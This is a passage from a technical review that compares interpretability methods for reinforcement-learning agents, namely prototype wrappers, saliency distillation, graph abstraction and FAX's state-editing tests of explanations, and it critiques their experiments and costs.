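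They also scored how concentrated and consistent the selections were. To measure consistency, they split the test students into two random halves and compared how often the policy selected each type of record in each half, and the rank correlations were all above 0.99. But any fixed policy should rank record types almost identically on two large random halves, whether or not the classifier uses the records it selects.

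The selections are another reason for caution. With one way of combining the records, the baseline kept the student's age in 99% of cases, while the new system kept it in 63% at one extreme setting and 93% at the other. The F1 scores were 0.923, 0.921 and 0.922 respectively. Since the score barely changed, age can't have been very important to accuracy. A policy that chose at random would keep an available record at least 51% of the time. Changing the recorded age and rerunning the classifier would show whether it used that record. Applying SHAP to the same trained system would fill the missing cell.

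### Prototypes wrapped around a trained agent

A wrapper can come close to combining an ordinary policy with a built-in explanation. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced PW-Net, a wrapper that makes a trained agent act by comparing its current state with example states, called prototypes. A prototype for "turn left" might be an image of a left-hand bend.

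The agent's encoder, which turns a state into a list of numbers, stays fixed. For each prototype $j$ of action $i$, the wrapper measures the distance $d_{ij}$ between its representations of the current state and the prototype, and calculates

$$a_i = \sum_j W_{ij} \log\frac{d_{ij}^2 + 1}{d_{ij}^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an identical state contributes 4.6 times the weight, and a state at a distance of 1 contributes 0.7 times the weight. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) sets out the training of a wrapper like this step by step. A person chooses the prototypes and the weights $W$, and training adjusts only the small networks that produce the representations, so that the wrapped agent copies the original's actions.

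Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of choosing the prototypes. Their own method groups encoded states by action and then picks a real state to represent each group. Another version, PW-Net*, learns the prototypes together with the rest of the wrapper. They repeated the wrapper's training five times and played 30 games each time, with these mean rewards:

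| Task | Original agent | Picked by hand or simple rule | Vamshi and Yang's method | Cluster centres | Learned with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 | −1.6 | −10.2 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 | −105.7 | 197.9 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 | −19.5 | 8.6 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 | −423.4 | 131.0 |

The wrapper barely reduced reward when the prototypes were well chosen, but reduced it a lot when the prototypes were learned with the wrapper. Vamshi and Yang attribute this to the conflict between learning prototypes and learning to act. However, the cluster centres were also fixed in advance and mostly did worse than the learned prototypes, so separating the two stages isn't enough by itself. Every version also trained for the same ten epochs, which may be too few for PW-Net*, the version that had to learn its prototypes.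 PW-Net* still used the original agent's encoder, so its result is weak evidence about training a whole agent with prototypes from the start.

For Car Racing and Pong, Vamshi and Yang measured the original agents again but took the figures for hand-picked prototypes from Kenny and colleagues' earlier experiments. The comparison in these two games is therefore less controlled than Vamshi and Yang describe.

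The prototypes explain the wrapped agent, which differs slightly from the original. In Pong, Vamshi and Yang's wrapped agent scored 15.0 and the original 12.1, so the two must have acted differently in some states. The prototypes could therefore be wrong about the original, though this doesn't matter to someone who deploys the wrapped agent. *ProtoX* avoids this problem by fitting prototypes to an agent's behaviour without replacing any part of the agent. Applying ProtoX to a wrapped agent and testing ProtoX's prototypes against the wrapper's own would compare the two methods on the same policy.

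None of these rewards measures faithfulness. In Vamshi and Yang's user study, two groups of 25 people predicted whether a simulated car would drive safely in 20 scenes. One group saw prototypes and the other received no explanation. The groups gave similar ratings in familiar scenes, but the prototype group was better at recognising that the car would fail on unfamiliar roads. The study doesn't compare prototypes with a post-hoc method either.

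Motional, a self-driving car company, has worked with MIT researchers on CW-Net, a wrapper that uses concepts instead of prototypes. MIT reports that CW-Net's explanations helped safety drivers predict a real car's behaviour on a private track, and that a larger simulation study with non-experts had similar results. Such studies are good evidence of simulatability. But a prototype can help people predict an agent without showing them which of the prototype's properties made it similar to the current state. If the robot with two matching sensors used a prototype of a wall, both sensors would read 1 in the prototype, so people couldn't tell from it that the robot ignores one of them.

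### Retraining a policy so that it is easier to explain

A designer can also retrain an agent so that ordinary post-hoc methods work better on it, without building an explanation into the agent. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2023) did this in *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation* to get clear saliency maps quickly. In a driving simulator that produced a frame every 0.05 seconds, a perturbation map took 0.97 seconds, so about 19 new frames arrived before it was ready. A gradient map took 0.0021 seconds but was noisy.

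Their method, DIGR, trains a new policy to copy the original's actions and penalises its gradients wherever the original's perturbation map shows little saliency. Write $P_i$ for the original policy's perturbation saliency at pixel $i$ and $G_i$ for the new policy's gradient saliency there. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[P_i \le \lambda]\; G_i\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{original}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}})\big]$$

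where $N$ is the number of pixels and the threshold $\lambda$ was 0.1. The second term keeps the new policy's actions close to the original's, and in all three tasks its performance was about the same.

In a grid task where a red agent fetches a green object, Xing and colleagues scored maps by whether they highlighted the agent and the object rather than empty squares. Gradient maps scored 0.840 for the original policy and 0.997 for the new one, where 1 is perfect. Perturbation maps of the original policy scored 0.989. But guided backpropagation, another fast gradient method, scored 0.993 on the original policy without retraining, so this test doesn't make a strong case for DIGR. The test also relies on the researchers' assumptions about what should matter, so it measures how plausible the maps are.

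Both kinds of map can describe both policies, so this experiment could have filled all four cells of a two-by-two design. Xing and colleagues even define all four maps, but their comparison leaves out perturbation maps of the new policy. Those maps would show whether the new policy really ignores the regions with small gradients. It might not, because a gradient measures only the response to a tiny change. Suppose the probability of braking depends on the brightness $x$ of one region:

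$$\pi(\text{brake}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(x - 0.5)}}$$

The gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.0009, so the region would be almost dark on a gradient map. Yet changing $x$ to 0 lowers the probability of braking from nearly 1 to nearly 0. DIGR's penalty could teach a policy to respond this way instead of ignoring the region. The new policies also resisted four kinds of adversarial attack better, but flat gradients might explain this too, because such attacks use gradients to find harmful changes.

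*ATA* (2025), short for Abstract-Train-Abstract, makes agents easier to summarise as graphs. Each node is a cluster of similar states, which a person uses to predict the agent's action in those states. The method trains the agent on simplified states, which produces larger clusters, then arranges the clusters so that the agent takes the same action in every state within a cluster. For example, an agent that receives its position only to the nearest metre has to act the same way throughout each metre, so a graph with one node per metre can describe its actions exactly.

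ATA's fidelity was up to 26.63% higher than the best earlier method's, its rewards stayed competitive, and people's predictions of the agent's actions became 35.7% more accurate on average. Fidelity here measures how well the graph predicts the agent's actions, which is correlational faithfulness. The gain may come partly from the simpler agent and partly from the better clustering. Running ATA's clustering on an ordinary agent, and the earlier clustering on ATA's agent, would show how much each contributed.

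### Testing explanations by editing the state

A fair comparison also needs a test that works for any explanation, whatever produced it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, check written explanations by running the agent on edited states, much as Atrey and colleagues did by hand. In their method, FAX, a language model drafts an explanation of another agent's action with the help of tools such as SHAP. It then goes through these steps:

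1. Split the draft into specific claims, such as that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron.
2. Mark the claims that rest only on unreliable tools or on the language model's general knowledge.
3. For each marked claim, plan up to three tests whose results could contradict it, such as removing the iron from the state.
4. Run the policy on the edited states and label the claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
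5. Rewrite the explanation, leaving out refuted claims and stating any others with suitable confidence.

Kim and colleagues tried this on three agents in Crafter, an open-world survival game. They had trained one to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Another language model used each explanation to make five predictions about what the agent would do in edited states, and the explanation's score was the share that came true. Across 41 scenarios and three runs, FAX averaged 0.46. The best alternative, a dashboard of raw tool outputs, scored 0.20. FAX without its tests scored 0.17, and asking the language model to reflect on its draft instead of running tests gave 0.18. The untested explanations were just as fluent and relevant as the tested ones.

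This is good evidence that the tests themselves helped, though FAX has an advantage on this measure because it keeps claims that survive state editing, and the score uses the same kind of check. The test questions also depend on the explanation, so one that makes a few simple claims may get easier questions than one that describes a whole strategy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a fixed set of test states. They also note that they didn't test human readers or compare FAX with a method that runs the agent equally often without targeting particular claims.

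Kim and colleagues' experiments on medical, credit and criminal-justice data show that an explanation can score well because the model being explained behaves as people would expect, so the choice of model can distort a comparison. A language model with no explanation tools scored 0.74, above FAX's 0.70, apparently because the classifiers' predictions fit common knowledge. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the language model fell to 0.68 according to the paper's text or 0.60 according to a table.

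Editing one feature at a time can also refute a true claim, just as it can make a perturbation map miss features that substitute for each other. Suppose an agent retreats if it sees a zombie or if its health is low, and both are true now. If FAX only removed the zombie or only restored the agent's health, the agent would still retreat, so FAX would wrongly reject both reasons. It would also have to test both edits together.

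A corroborated claim may still go beyond the evidence. If removing the iron stops the agent from making a pickaxe, the action depends on the iron, but the agent may not have been making the pickaxe to gather the iron.

### What each approach costs

The approaches differ in when a designer has to pay for explanations and in which agents they can explain.

| Approach | Effect on return | Main computation | Human input | Use on someone else's agent |
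|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | None | Often repeated for every explanation | Usually none | Yes, though many methods need to run it |
| Joint training | Can raise or lower it | During the agent's training | Sometimes many labels | No |
| Prototype wrapper | Small with well-chosen prototypes | A short extra training stage | A few examples, unless chosen automatically | Only with access to its encoder |
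| Retrained copy (DIGR) | Small in the published tests | Before deployment | None | Yes, but it explains the copy |

Extra training is worthwhile if people need many explanations. For the driving task, Xing and colleagues prepared 2,500 perturbation maps, which at 0.97 seconds each would take about 40 minutes. Explaining every frame would require that many maps for just over two minutes of driving. These figures leave out the time needed to train the new policy. Selecting prototypes with Vamshi and Yang's method took about seven hours, or two with parallel processing. A person investigating one strange action would get an explanation sooner by waiting a second for a perturbation map.

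Verifying each explanation takes extra computation. FAX used about 38,700 tokens (the units of text that language models process) per question, compared with 14,900 without its tests. It also needs an agent it can run and states it can edit sensibly. Both are easier to get in a game than from a car's camera.

The amount of human input varies even among jointly trained agents. *Free-Lunch Saliency* showed that built-in attention needs no labels, while causal self-talk used the simulator's record of where every tag was. Choosing prototypes by hand is easy for a car on a track, but Vamshi and Yang consider it impractical for a simulated humanoid with 17 continuous controls.

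Changing either the agent or the explanation can require more training. If a developer updates a policy, a wrapper or explanation network fitted to the old policy may no longer describe the new one. A jointly trained module can learn along with the update, but adding a concept to it later may require retraining the agent, and the explanation would then describe a different agent. This matters most after a failure such as a car crash, when an investigator needs to explain the policy that was driving. If that policy has no built-in explanation, only a post-hoc method can provide one.
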